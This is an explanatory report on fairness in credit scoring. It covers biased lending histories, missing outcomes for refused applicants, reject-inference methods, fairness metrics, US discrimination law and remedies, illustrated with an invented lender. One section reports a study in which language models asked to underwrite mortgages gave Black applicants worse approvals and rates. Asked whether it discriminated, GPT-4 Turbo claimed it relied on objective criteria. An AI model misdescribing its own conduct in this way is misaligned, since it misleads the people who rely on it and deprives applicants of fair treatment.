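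At Tarnbrook, officers approved 30 percent of white applicants who scored from 545 to 564 but only 15 percent of Black applicants in the same range, because they had telephoned fewer of the Black applicants. At those rates, officers would have approved 18 percent of these applicants in a district where 80 percent of them are Black, and 27 percent where 20 percent are Black. If analysts trained a model to predict these approvals using district but not race, it would predict an approval rate 9 points higher in the second district without using any data on race or defaults. It might also reproduce officers' decisions very closely, and so do well on the usual tests of accuracy.

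Researchers disagree about whether past lending decisions contain enough bias to matter. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer. Gaps in access were smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, though gaps in cost were slightly larger. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found a smaller role for unequal treatment by lenders than earlier research had. Even a small bias is worse in training data than in one loan officer's decisions, because the model applies it consistently to every application.

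A model trained on repayment does not directly copy loan officers' judgements, but it still learns only from the people they approved. That is a separate problem and needs its own remedies.

### Language models as underwriters

A scorecard learns from a lender's loans, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. In the process, it picks up associations between groups, places and money that nobody chose to put in. A lender that asks one for a credit recommendation therefore brings in history from outside its own lending.

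In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took real mortgage applications from American public records, gave each one an invented credit score and race, and asked eight language models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Because the researchers assigned the race themselves, any difference in a model's answers to two otherwise identical applications had to come from its response to race.

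The main test used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. The models also treated older applicants worse, and Hispanic applicants worse by a smaller margin than Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues found no strong evidence of a difference between men and women or between white and Asian applicants. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in judging loans, it replied that it relied on objective criteria.

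Hiding race didn't eliminate the gaps. They also appeared when the only clue to race was a name that people associate with one race or a city with a larger Black population, and an ordinary loan file contains both a name and a city.

These models were not reflecting a real difference in risk. In a separate set of approved mortgages with repayment records, Bowen and colleagues found similar delinquency rates among Black and white borrowers. When they withheld race, the model proposed interest rates that tracked those of real lenders, with no racial gap after they controlled for credit risk. When they disclosed race, it proposed substantially higher rates for Black borrowers. Here the complaint of misjudgement holds, and the model overstated the risk of Black borrowers, as critics of scoring usually expect. This doesn't contradict Bakker and colleagues, because approved mortgage borrowers are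 a small and carefully selected part of the population.

When the instructions included a sentence telling the model to use no bias, it approved Black and white applicants equally often at every level of credit score, and the average gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 percentage points to 0.14. But this was one kind of test, and a lender can't assume the sentence would have the same effect on a different task or with a new version of the model. The remaining gap in interest rates also shows that equal approvals don't guarantee equal terms.

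The eight models are now more than a year old, and lenders can buy far more capable ones. Bowen and colleagues saw similar patterns across several generations and concluded that better models would not necessarily have smaller gaps, but only new tests can establish whether the models on sale in late 2026 still have them. Some lenders already have a general-purpose model draft the memo that a loan officer reads first, using a file that includes the applicant's name and address, though few would let one approve mortgages. Tarnbrook could test for gaps cheaply by taking 500 old applications, having the model write each memo twice with only the name changed, and counting how often the recommendation or list of risks changes. It could then do the same with the city, and repeat the tests each time the supplier updates the model.

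## Allowing for the applicants who were refused

Tarnbrook approves about 6,870 of its 10,000 applicants in a year (all its figures are invented). Two years later it knows which of those borrowers defaulted, but it has no outcomes for the 3,130 applicants it refused, a problem known as selective labels. The next scorecard is built only from data on approved applicants, but it has to score everyone who applies.

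Some lenders are missing repayment outcomes for a far larger share of applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public records of LendingClub, an American online lender. They contain 53,367 finished loans from 2012, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 applications that the company rejected that year. Repayment is therefore unknown for 86 percent of the applications. The loan amounts in the two sets of records also aren't fully comparable, because a rejected application shows the amount the person asked for, while a loan record may show a smaller amount set by the credit department.

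### How the gap distorts a score and its test

The harm depends on how the lender chose whom to refuse. If software refuses people on recorded facts alone, the borrowers with a given record are a fair sample of everyone with that record. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", even though the refusals aren't random. But the data include few or no borrowers well below the cut-off, so to score people there, the lender has to assume that the pattern above it continues. A logistic regression can extend a trend in this way, but boosted trees give people beyond the edge of the data roughly the same forecast as people at the edge.

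Officers create a harder problem when they use facts that nobody records. Suppose 1,000 Tarnbrook applicants have the same record and 160 of them would default if they all got loans. Officers telephone them and approve the 200 with the best explanations, of whom 16 default. The next scorecard then predicts that 8 percent of people with this record will default, when the true rate is 16 percent. It gives them 572 points instead of 550, which puts them above the cut-off of 565. If the system then approves all of them without a phone call, Tarnbrook loses an average of $360 on each loan.

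Testing the scorecard on later loans doesn't reveal the error, because officers picked those borrowers in the same way. To see it, a lender needs outcomes for people it would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such outcomes from Monedo, an online company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 39,579 applications in the ordinary way and rejected 18,047. It also approved 1,967 applicants at random, whatever their scores. Among the ordinary borrowers, 39 percent fell three months behind, compared with 66 percent of those approved at random.

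When Kozodoi and his co-authors tested a scorecard only on ordinary borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically wrong by 0.12. In most published comparisons, the gap between a plain scorecard and the best machine-learning model is smaller than that. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, had already shown how testing this way can mislead a lender choosing between models. They trained many versions of one model and ranked them by AUC, once on approved applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so picking the version that did best on approved applicants was about as good as picking at random.

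The distortion also affects tests for discrimination. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misstates how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

A lender can also mislead itself by using a model to check whether its refusals were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small Malaysian firms, built from the bank statements of approved applicants. The scorecard rated 256 of 264 refused firms high risk, and the paper presents this as evidence that the refusals were based on genuine risk. But none of the 264 firms had a repayment record, so the ratings show only that the scorecard agrees with the earlier decisions.

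### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. They all require the lender to have kept the refused applications, which privacy rules may forbid, as they did at the Chinese lender that brought its officers back. Each method also makes an assumption about the missing repayment outcomes. The example of the 1,000 applicants with identical records, whose true default rate is 16 percent, shows how the assumption affects the estimate.

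Reweighting uses each approved borrower to represent similar people who were refused. Tarnbrook approved one in five of these applicants, so each loan counts five times. Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, give the general formula for this weight, which is 1 divided by the chance of approval. The 16 defaults become 80 in 1,000, and the estimate stays at 8 percent. Reweighting can correct the mix of records in the data, but it assumes that approved and refused people with the same record repay equally often. The telephone calls made that assumption false. Reweighting also can't be used where the lender approved nobody. Mancisidor and colleagues reviewed the published tests and found none in which it had brought a significant improvement.

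A lender can instead assign outcomes to the refused applicants. The crudest method counts all of them as defaults, which gives 816 defaults in 1,000. Hard cut-off augmentation scores them with the existing model and counts those above a chosen level of risk as defaults. Parcelling sorts them into score bands and assigns defaults at random within each band, at a rate the analyst picks. If Tarnbrook assumes the refused applicants are twice as risky as the approved ones, its estimated default rate for the whole group is 14.4 percent and it should refuse the group. If it assumes they are 1.25 times as risky, the estimate is 9.6 percent and it should approve the whole group. A factor of 2.25 would give the correct rate, but Tarnbrook's records contain no evidence for that factor.

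Some lenders look for other evidence about refused applicants, such as whether they kept up payments on another company's loan. Blattner and Nelson used this method to judge refused mortgage applicants. It relies on people treating different debts alike, and it leaves out those who got no credit anywhere.

The economist James Heckman published a correction in 1979 that tries to estimate what the officers knew. It uses two equations. One predicts approval from the recorded facts and leaves an unexplained part, *u*, and the other predicts the tendency to default and leaves an unexplained part, *v*. If officers approve people because of good news that the records lack, people with a high *u* will tend to have a low *v*. The correlation between the two, *ρ*, is then negative. Among approved borrowers, the average of *v* is

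*ρ* × *φ*(*z*) ÷ *Φ*(*z*)

Here *z* measures how strongly the recorded facts favour approval, *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*, which equals the chance of approval. The fraction *φ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*) is 0.20 for someone with a 90 percent chance of approval and 1.40 for someone with a 20 percent chance. The correction is about seven times as large for the second person because officers who approve an unlikely applicant must have had an unusually good reason.

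The method assumes that *u* and *v* follow a two-dimensional bell curve, which nobody can check for people without outcomes. It works best if the lender knows something that affects approval but not repayment, such as whether a computer happened to send the file to a strict officer. Published results are mixed. In Monedo-style simulations, Kozodoi and his co-authors found that Heckman's correction beat their own method only when staff overruled the scorecard on more than a fifth of applications, compared with about 3 percent at Tarnbrook.

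Self-learning uses a model trained on past borrowers to score the refused applicants, adds the most confident forecasts to the data as if they were real outcomes, and repeats the process with the enlarged data. This assumes that confident forecasts are correct, even for people unlike any past borrower. If they aren't, each round builds on the previous round's mistakes. Kozodoi and his co-authors added several precautions. They left out the refused applicants least like past borrowers, and also those most like them, who would add little. They assigned the outcomes with a cautious logistic regression and used boosted trees for the final score. They also added more defaults than good loans, because refused applicants are riskier on average.

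More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A German bank recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. In 2013 a team published a correction for the missing outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of the same researchers, reproduced the result and concluded that the bank's data can't identify what the method was correcting for. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains a model with such methods, its accuracy can rise while its recall, the share of actual defaulters it catches, collapses. If 5 people in 100 default, a model that flags nobody is 95 percent accurate but has zero recall.

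### What the remedies achieved at Monedo

Monedo's random loans let Kozodoi and his co-authors compare the remedies using real outcomes. The last column shows the average share of bad loans a lender would get if it approved the best-scoring 20 to 40 percent of applicants, as Monedo did.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
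| Count them all as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's correction (two-step version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning with the added precautions | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every refused applicant as a default did serious damage. The traditional remedies made almost no difference, and the new method lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. Its inventors call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential.

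They gained much more by correcting the test. Their method keeps the refused applicants in the test data and randomly marks each one as repaying or defaulting, with the probability based on her old score. At Tarnbrook, a refused applicant with 530 points has an estimated default risk of 27 percent, so she counts as a default in about 27 of every 100 runs. The analysts calculate the AUC, or any other measure, in each run and average the results. This reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The old score is biased, but in simulations even a badly corrupted one gave better estimates than leaving the refused applicants out.

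They estimated that self-learning would add $2.97 of profit per loan, assuming an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half the money on a default. Using the corrected test to decide how many applicants to approve would add $29.27. These estimates are based on typical American loan terms, not Monedo's accounts, so the ratio between them is more informative than the dollar amounts.

Monedo's market was also extreme, since two-thirds of its applicants were bad risks. In the simulations, self-learning helped only when the lender approved fewer than a fifth of applicants. Tarnbrook approves more than two-thirds, so it would probably gain little from self-learning.

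### Buying the missing outcomes

Lending to some of the refused applicants is the only remedy that provides data on how they repay. Each year Tarnbrook's system refuses 2,500 people with scores below 545. Suppose it picks 100 of them at random, lends each of them $6,000, and 25 default. The 75 good loans earn $45,000 and the 25 bad ones lose $135,000, so the experiment costs $90,000.

Unlike the coin toss in the referral band, this random sample shows how refused people would have repaid. It also needs a much weaker assumption than the other remedies. The lender knows that it picked one refused person in 25, so each loan in the sample stands for 25 refused people, whatever the officers knew about them and however the old scorecard rated them.

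With only 100 loans, chance alone could produce anything from about 17 to 33 defaults, so Tarnbrook would learn that the group's default rate is well above the lender's 10 percent limit, but not which applicants are good risks. Tarnbrook would recover the $90,000 if the results led it to about 320 more customers as profitable as those who score 585. That is more likely if it tests scores where it might plausibly change its policy. Loans to applicants who score 545 lose about $500 each on average, so 100 of them would cost about $50,000. Loans of $1,000 would cost a sixth as much, but people who manage small payments may still default on large ones.

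The experiment also harms the 25 borrowers who default, each of whom ends up with debt collectors and a damaged credit file because of a loan the lender expected to be risky. Tarnbrook can exclude people whose income plainly can't cover the payments, but it will then learn nothing about them.

### When officers demanded more of one group

Selective labels also change how past discrimination affects the score. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that under certain conditions a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced officers favours the group they discriminated against, although many people assume it must inherit the prejudice. Durand's women borrowers, who repaid better than the men, may have been an early case.

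Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants have identical records. In each group, 400 people have a 4 percent chance of default, 300 have a 10 percent chance and 300 have a 20 percent chance. The records don't show each applicant's risk, but officers can find it out by telephone. They approve white applicants with a risk of up to 10 percent, and Black applicants only if their risk is 4 percent.

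| Per 1,000 applicants (invented) | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by officers | 700 | 400 |
| Defaults among those approved | 46 | 16 |
| Default rate among those approved | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Default rate if all 1,000 had got loans | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| "Default rate" if every refusal counts as a default | 34.6% | 61.6% |

A model trained on repayment data, with race as an input, would forecast a 4.0 percent risk for Black applicants and 6.6 percent for white ones, which puts Black applicants 15 points ahead on Tarnbrook's scale. The harsher the officers were on Black applicants, the lower the risk among the few they approved, and the more the model favours the group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

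The model underestimates risk for both groups, and its error is larger for Black applicants. Tarnbrook would lose an average of $36 a loan if it relied on the model to approve all 2,000 people. The reversal also doesn't compensate the 300 Black applicants whom officers refused while approving equally risky white applicants.

The result depends on what the model learns to predict. A model that copies the officers' decisions also copies their prejudice, as in the earlier example with districts. The same happens if analysts count refusals as defaults, as in the last row of the table. This is the crudest form of reject inference, and it can turn a reversal back into discrimination. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the repayment records are fair, which is false if collectors treated the groups differently.

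What the officers knew and how they discriminated also matter. If they saw only the recorded facts, the approved borrowers are no better than their records suggest, and there is nothing to reverse. The same is true of Tarnbrook's unequal telephone calls if its officers chose whom to call without regard to risk, because the approved borrowers in both groups had met the same standard and will repay equally well. A model trained on their repayment would neither disadvantage nor favour Black applicants, and the records would show no sign of the people who were never called.

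Lenders must remove race from the model, which makes the direction of the effect unpredictable. In the example, a model with no information about race would forecast 5.6 percent for everyone. If a field such as district reveals race almost perfectly, the reversal returns. Rambachan and Roth show that with a partial proxy the effect can go either way, depending on whether the applicants whom officers were only just willing to approve look more like one group or the other in the recorded data.

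They tested the theory on police searches instead of loans. They took New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013 and deleted some of the searches to imitate police with different degrees of prejudice against Black people. As the imitated prejudice grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband rated fewer Black people as high risk, while a model that predicted whether police would search them rated more of them as high risk. The results supported the theory, but because the researchers had created the prejudice themselves, the test doesn't show how often real lenders' records meet the theory's conditions. A lender can find out whether its own records do by using its random sample to check whether its scores underestimate one group's risk more than another's.

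### How a refusal affects the next application

Refused applicants lose years in which they might have built a credit record, and even a model that came to favour them couldn't restore those years. Suppose two people who have never borrowed each score 560 at Tarnbrook, and an officer approves one and refuses the other. Three years later the first has repaid her loan, and her credit file is old enough to move her into the next range on the scorecard, which adds 17 points. She now scores 577, which is above the cut-off, while the second still scores 560.

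But a loan can also damage a record. If the first borrower had missed two payments, she would have lost 44 points and gained 17 for the older file, and would now score 533. So lending more to a group raises its scores only if enough of the new borrowers repay.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, turned this into a mathematical model. (This Liu is a computer scientist, not the Liu who studied the Chinese lender.) A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by a fixed amount, a default lowers it by a larger one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A gain of 75 points and a loss of 150 are plausible values. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected change in score is

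75 × (1 − *p*) − 150 × *p* = 75 − 225*p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below one in three. Tarnbrook's own profit is positive only below one in ten.

| Chance of default | Expected change in score | Tarnbrook's expected profit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +64 | $300 |
| 15% | +41 | −$300 |
| 30% | +8 | −$1,200 |
| 50% | −38 | −$2,400 |

People between the two limits would benefit on average from a loan, but the lender would lose money on it. If the lender approves more and more of a disadvantaged group, starting with the applicants most likely to repay, the group's average score first rises, then levels off, then falls. Liu and her co-authors call this the outcome curve. A lender that only maximises profit stops while the average is still rising, so under these assumptions it never lowers a group's average score, but it may miss most of the possible improvement.

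They then added two rules meant to help the disadvantaged group. One requires equal approval rates in both groups, and the other requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Either rule can raise the group's average score by more than profit-seeking does, but either can also push lending so far that the average falls. The danger is greatest when the group is small, because a lender that has to equalise approval rates will keep the rate for its large group close to the most profitable level and make nearly all the adjustment in the small one. The rule about people who would repay is often more cautious, but in some populations it leads the lender to approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would with no rule.

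The case for such rules is stronger when scoring errors lead the lender to underestimate a group's ability to repay, because it then starts by lending too little and can lend more before scores begin to fall. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender decides how much profit to give up and approves the people whose scores would gain most. That requires a good estimate of how loans change scores, which few lenders have.

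Their model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, let a refusal lower the score as well, and asked whether a fairer policy could also leave the lender better off when people come back for another loan. It can, because the expected profit on a second loan can outweigh the expected loss on the first. In Tarnbrook's figures, an applicant who scores 560 has an 11.8 percent chance of default, so the lender expects to lose $107 on her first loan. If she repays, she returns with 577 points and an expected profit of $186 on the second. Multiplied by her 88 percent chance of repaying, that is worth $164 today, so approving her earns an expected $57 overall. The same calculation gives a loss for an applicant at 555, so counting the second loan lowers the cut-off by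 a few points.

Valdrighi and his co-authors simulated 500,000 applicants, using the scores and repayment rates of Black and white Americans from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report. A repaid loan added 75 points to an applicant's score, a default took away 150 and a refusal took away 50. The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants in the first round was about 655. Once the applicants applied again, every cut-off between about 580 and 655 had a lower alternative that was better for the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. When a repaid loan added only 37.5 points, this was true only between about 620 and 655.

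The gain disappeared when the rule also raised the cut-off for white applicants to bring the groups closer together. White people made up 88 percent of simulated applicants, and the lender lost more by turning away good white customers than it gained from new Black customers. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn lenders against measuring success by accuracy. In one simulation, where defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them, the lender's accuracy improved as it approved more Black applicants, but only because many of them defaulted and then became easier to refuse correctly.

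The argument is weaker for a real lender, because a borrower who builds a good record can take it to a competitor. Tarnbrook would bear the $107 loss, and another company might earn the $186. At 560 points, the first loan pays for itself only if about two-thirds of the good borrowers come back. The simulated lender also sets separate cut-offs by race, which may be unlawful, and both teams assumed how far scores move instead of measuring it.

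Tarnbrook's random sample could supply that measurement. Three years after making the 100 loans, Tarnbrook could, if privacy rules allow, compare the bureau scores of everyone who received one with those of the people in the same draw who did not. Chance decided who got a loan, so a large difference between the two groups would show how a refusal affects a credit record.

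## Measuring and reducing unequal refusal rates

Tarnbrook can allow for the missing outcomes and still refuse one group far more often than another. Its managers then have to decide whether the gap is a fault in the system, and the usual measures can give opposite answers about the same score. Some of the remedies also conflict with American law, which changed in 2026. (All of Tarnbrook's figures are invented.)

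### Three ways to measure a gap

The quickest measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the less successful group divided by that of the most successful group. A ratio of 1 means that the lender approves both groups equally often. In 1978, American employment regulators adopted a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign for hiring tests, and some lenders use the same threshold. A lender can calculate the ratio as soon as it has made its decisions, because the calculation needs no repayment data, but the ratio doesn't account for any difference in risk between the groups.

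Error rates come closer to what a reliable applicant would complain about. Analysts measure the share of people in each group who are refused among those who would repay. Because of selective labels (the lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes), the lender has to estimate this share, ideally by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

Calibration by group tests the score instead of the decision. Analysts compare the default rates of people in different groups who have the same score, as Bakker and colleagues did for Black and white Americans.

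Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, sort the published measures into these three families and warn that most of these measures depend on the cut-off. If Tarnbrook lowered its cut-off until it approved everybody, the adverse impact ratio would rise to 1 even though the score had not changed. A lender should therefore run the tests at its actual cut-off and again some points above and below it.

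Their own measure avoids the cut-off by comparing the size of the model's errors in each group. On American mortgage records, all four kinds of model they tried, from logistic regression to a neural network, had unequal errors, which suggests that the inequality comes more from the data than from the choice of method. But those public records show which applications lenders refused, not which borrowers defaulted, so the models were predicting lenders' decisions.

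### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups of 9,000 people each apply to Tarnbrook, and its score sorts them into a safe band and a risky band. In both groups, 5 percent of people in the safe band default and 50 percent in the risky band do, so the score is calibrated. On average, a $6,000 loan earns $300 in the safe band and loses $2,400 in the risky one, so Tarnbrook refuses everyone in the risky band.

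| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe band | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Risky band | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Approved | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| People who would repay | 8,100 | 7,200 |
| Of those, refused | 500 (6.2%) | 1,500 (20.8%) |
| Default rate among those approved | 5% | 5% |

Three measures of Tarnbrook's decisions give different results, all of them accurate. A calibration check shows no problem. The ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which is below the warning line. Among reliable applicants, Tarnbrook refuses those in group B more than three times as often.

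Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that this conflict is unavoidable in nearly all cases. They showed that a score can have three properties at once only if the groups default equally often or the forecasts are perfect: the score is calibrated in each group, people who repay have the same average forecast in both groups, and people who default also have the same average forecast in both groups.

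The proof is short. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *x* the average forecast risk among its members who repay, and *y* the average among those who default. In a calibrated score, the forecasts for a group average out to its default rate, so

(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

Rearranging gives *x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, but the right side differs whenever the default rates differ. The equation then holds for both groups only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning the score predicts perfectly who will default. In the example, *p* is 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. People who would repay have an average forecast of 7.8 percent in group A and 14.4 percent in group B, although every forecast is accurate for its band.

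Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related result about decisions in 2017. If approved borrowers in both groups default at the same rate, but the groups' overall default rates differ, the lender cannot, in each group, both refuse the same share of people who would repay and approve the same share of people who would default.

The theorem limits what a lender can equalise, but better data can still shrink the gap. Suppose bank-account data let Tarnbrook split the risky band into two halves, one with a 9 percent default rate and the other with 91 percent. Tarnbrook can now lend to the better half at a small profit. Its approval rates rise to 94.4 percent in group A and 83.3 percent in group B, a ratio of 0.88, and it refuses only 0.6 and 1.9 percent, respectively, of the people who would repay. The lender and both groups gain, so a lender should look for better information before it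 considers any remedy that costs money.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, for instance by requiring 565 points from white applicants and 600 from Black ones. It also includes deliberately using a proxy, such as choosing a district because of who lives there.

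Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification. The Supreme Court recognised it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, where a company required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Suppose Tarnbrook refused everybody with less than two years in their current job. The rule might exclude more women than men, because more women have recently returned to work after having children. Tarnbrook would have to show that the rule served a legitimate business need. Even then it could lose if a less discriminatory alternative, such as a scoring model with a smaller gap between groups, would have met that need about as well.

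Avoiding disparate impact conflicts with avoiding disparate treatment when a lender tries to repair a model. Analysts need data on race or sex to measure disparate impact, but if they use those data to adjust the model, they may be accused of disparate treatment. How far they can go is legally disputed, and lenders' caution about this has determined which remedies they use.

### Testing without a record of race

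For loans other than mortgages, American analysts usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. Suppose 40 percent of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Three of every 100,000 Black Americans live in her neighbourhood, and one of every 100,000 white Americans does. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the chance that she is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67 percent. When analysts add up approvals by group, she counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one.

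Such estimates can hide a gap, as guesses from ZIP codes did for VantageScore. If Tarnbrook had only a guessed group for each of the 18,000 applicants, and the guesses were right for 80 percent of each group, among approved and refused applicants alike, it would measure approval rates of 84.4 and 71.1 percent. The true ratio of 0.75 would appear as 0.84, and a model that should have been flagged would pass. Errors related to income or neighbourhood could distort the result in either direction. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites research which found that the choice of method for estimating race substantially changed the measured gaps in mortgage prices.

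Lenders are allowed to ask borrowers their race to test their own lending, but few do. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who test American lending models or oversee the testing, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Many lenders adopted BISG after the regulator indicated in a white paper that they could use it, and having an accepted estimate gave them a reason not to ask borrowers directly. According to one engineer, firms tested mostly for race and sex, although the law covers more characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

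The interviews also show how much the result depends on the lender's choice of measure. Some lenders use the adverse impact ratio. Others use the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores, or the percentage-point difference in approval rates. One lawyer's institution compares each group's forecasts with its past default rate and treats the model as low-risk if the forecasts don't make the historical gap worse. That is close to a calibration test, and Tarnbrook's two-band score would pass it easily.

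### Dropping inputs and searching for other models

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed relied on dropping inputs. They remove an input, refit the model, record the loss of accuracy and the change in the gap, then restore that input and remove the next. Other lenders build thousands of versions with different inputs, groupings and settings, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance.

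| Version of Tarnbrook's scorecard (invented) | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0.780 | 0.75 |
| Without late payments | 0.735 | 0.80 |
| Without age of credit file | 0.774 | 0.78 |
| Without time in current job | 0.777 | 0.75 |
| Without share of card limits in use | 0.766 | 0.81 |
| Best of 2,000 searched versions | 0.776 | 0.83 |

The table shows that the tolerance matters as much as the method. If Tarnbrook's managers accept no loss of AUC, they must keep the original card. If they accept a 1 percent loss, they can use any version with an AUC of at least 0.772, and the searched version is the best of these. The card that leaves out the share of limits in use becomes acceptable only at 2 percent.

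Removing an input from a credit model works poorly when the inputs overlap, because the refitted model can get much of the same information from those that remain. Atif and Giudici describe research which found that refitting a model without a suspect input did not necessarily restore fairness and could considerably reduce accuracy. In some cases it worked better to keep the fitted model and neutralise the input so that it no longer affected anyone's score. Because the model is not refitted, the other inputs cannot take on the effect of the neutralised one.

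A broad search can succeed because many models predict about equally well while refusing different people. But the small gap in the best of 2,000 versions is probably partly due to luck, so Tarnbrook should measure the gap again on new applications. It should also check that the gap for another group has not widened. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders have to consider a grid of protected groups, and that reducing the disparity for all of them at once can be very hard.

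### Reweighting and separate cut-offs

Analysts can reweight past loans to narrow a gap between groups, much as they do to allow for refused applicants. In a common version, each loan gets a weight that removes the link between group and outcome:

weight = (group's share of all loans × outcome's share of all loans) ÷ share of loans with both

Suppose Tarnbrook had repayment records for all 18,000 people in the two groups. Half of them belong to group B, 15 percent default, and 10 percent are group B members who default. Each group B default gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 0.75, and each group A default gets 1.5. Once Tarnbrook applies the weights, both groups have a weighted default rate of 15 percent.

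Reweighting would not change any decision in the example. With the score band as its only input, the refitted model forecasts 5.9 percent risk in the safe band and 47.6 percent in the risky one, so Tarnbrook still refuses applicants in the risky band. Reweighting helps only when the model has inputs, such as district, that had served partly as a substitute for group. It also makes the forecasts less accurate, which matters to a lender that sets its cut-off based on profit.

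Using a separate cut-off for each group changes the decisions directly. Tarnbrook could equalise either approval rates or the share of good payers it refuses, by lending more to group B or less to group A.

| What Tarnbrook does (invented) | Approved, A and B | Good payers refused, A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the risky band in both groups | 88.9% and 66.7% | 6.2% and 20.8% | $4.2 million |
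| Equalises approvals by lending more to B | 88.9% and 88.9% | 6.2% and 6.9% | −$0.6 million |
| Equalises approvals by lending less to A | 66.7% and 66.7% | 29.6% and 20.8% | $3.6 million |
| Equalises refusals of good payers by lending more to B | 88.9% and 90.1% | 6.2% and 6.2% | −$0.9 million |
| Equalises refusals of good payers by lending less to A | 75.0% and 66.7% | 20.8% and 20.8% | $3.8 million |

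The cheapest ways for a lender to equalize the rates refuse safe people in group A and do nothing for group B. A rule that demands equal rates without saying how to reach them therefore gives the lender a reason to make one group worse off. Lending more to group B would also hurt some borrowers, since equal approval rates would put 2,000 more of its members into debt and 1,000 of them would default.

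The example exaggerates the cost because it has only two bands. The lender loses little on real applicants just below the cut-off (about $120 each at a 12 percent risk of default), so an adjustment is expensive only if it is large.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro estimated how different rules for approving loans would affect a lender's profit. They used the scores and repayment rates of about 300,000 Americans from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report, and assumed that the lender breaks even when 18 percent of borrowers default. Setting the most profitable cut-off for each race would earn the maximum. One cut-off for everybody would earn 99.3 percent of that. Equalising approval rates across races among people who would repay would earn 92.8 percent. Equalising them among people who would default as well would earn 80.2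 percent, and equalising overall approval rates would earn 69.8 percent.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" recommends approving people who would repay at the same rate in every group, a rule it names equal opportunity, partly because the rule rewards lenders for collecting better data about every group. The paper's figures come from a single round of lending with scores from 2003, so they are a better guide to which rules cost lenders more than to how much each would cost today. In the United States, separate cut-offs by race would also be disparate treatment.

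### Measuring how far refused applicants have to go

A lender can pass all these tests and still make it harder for refused applicants from one group to gain approval. Fang and colleagues measure the smallest change a refused applicant would need to be approved. In their illustration, one applicant needs $200 more income and another, otherwise comparable, needs $400. On real mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model satisfied the standard measures.

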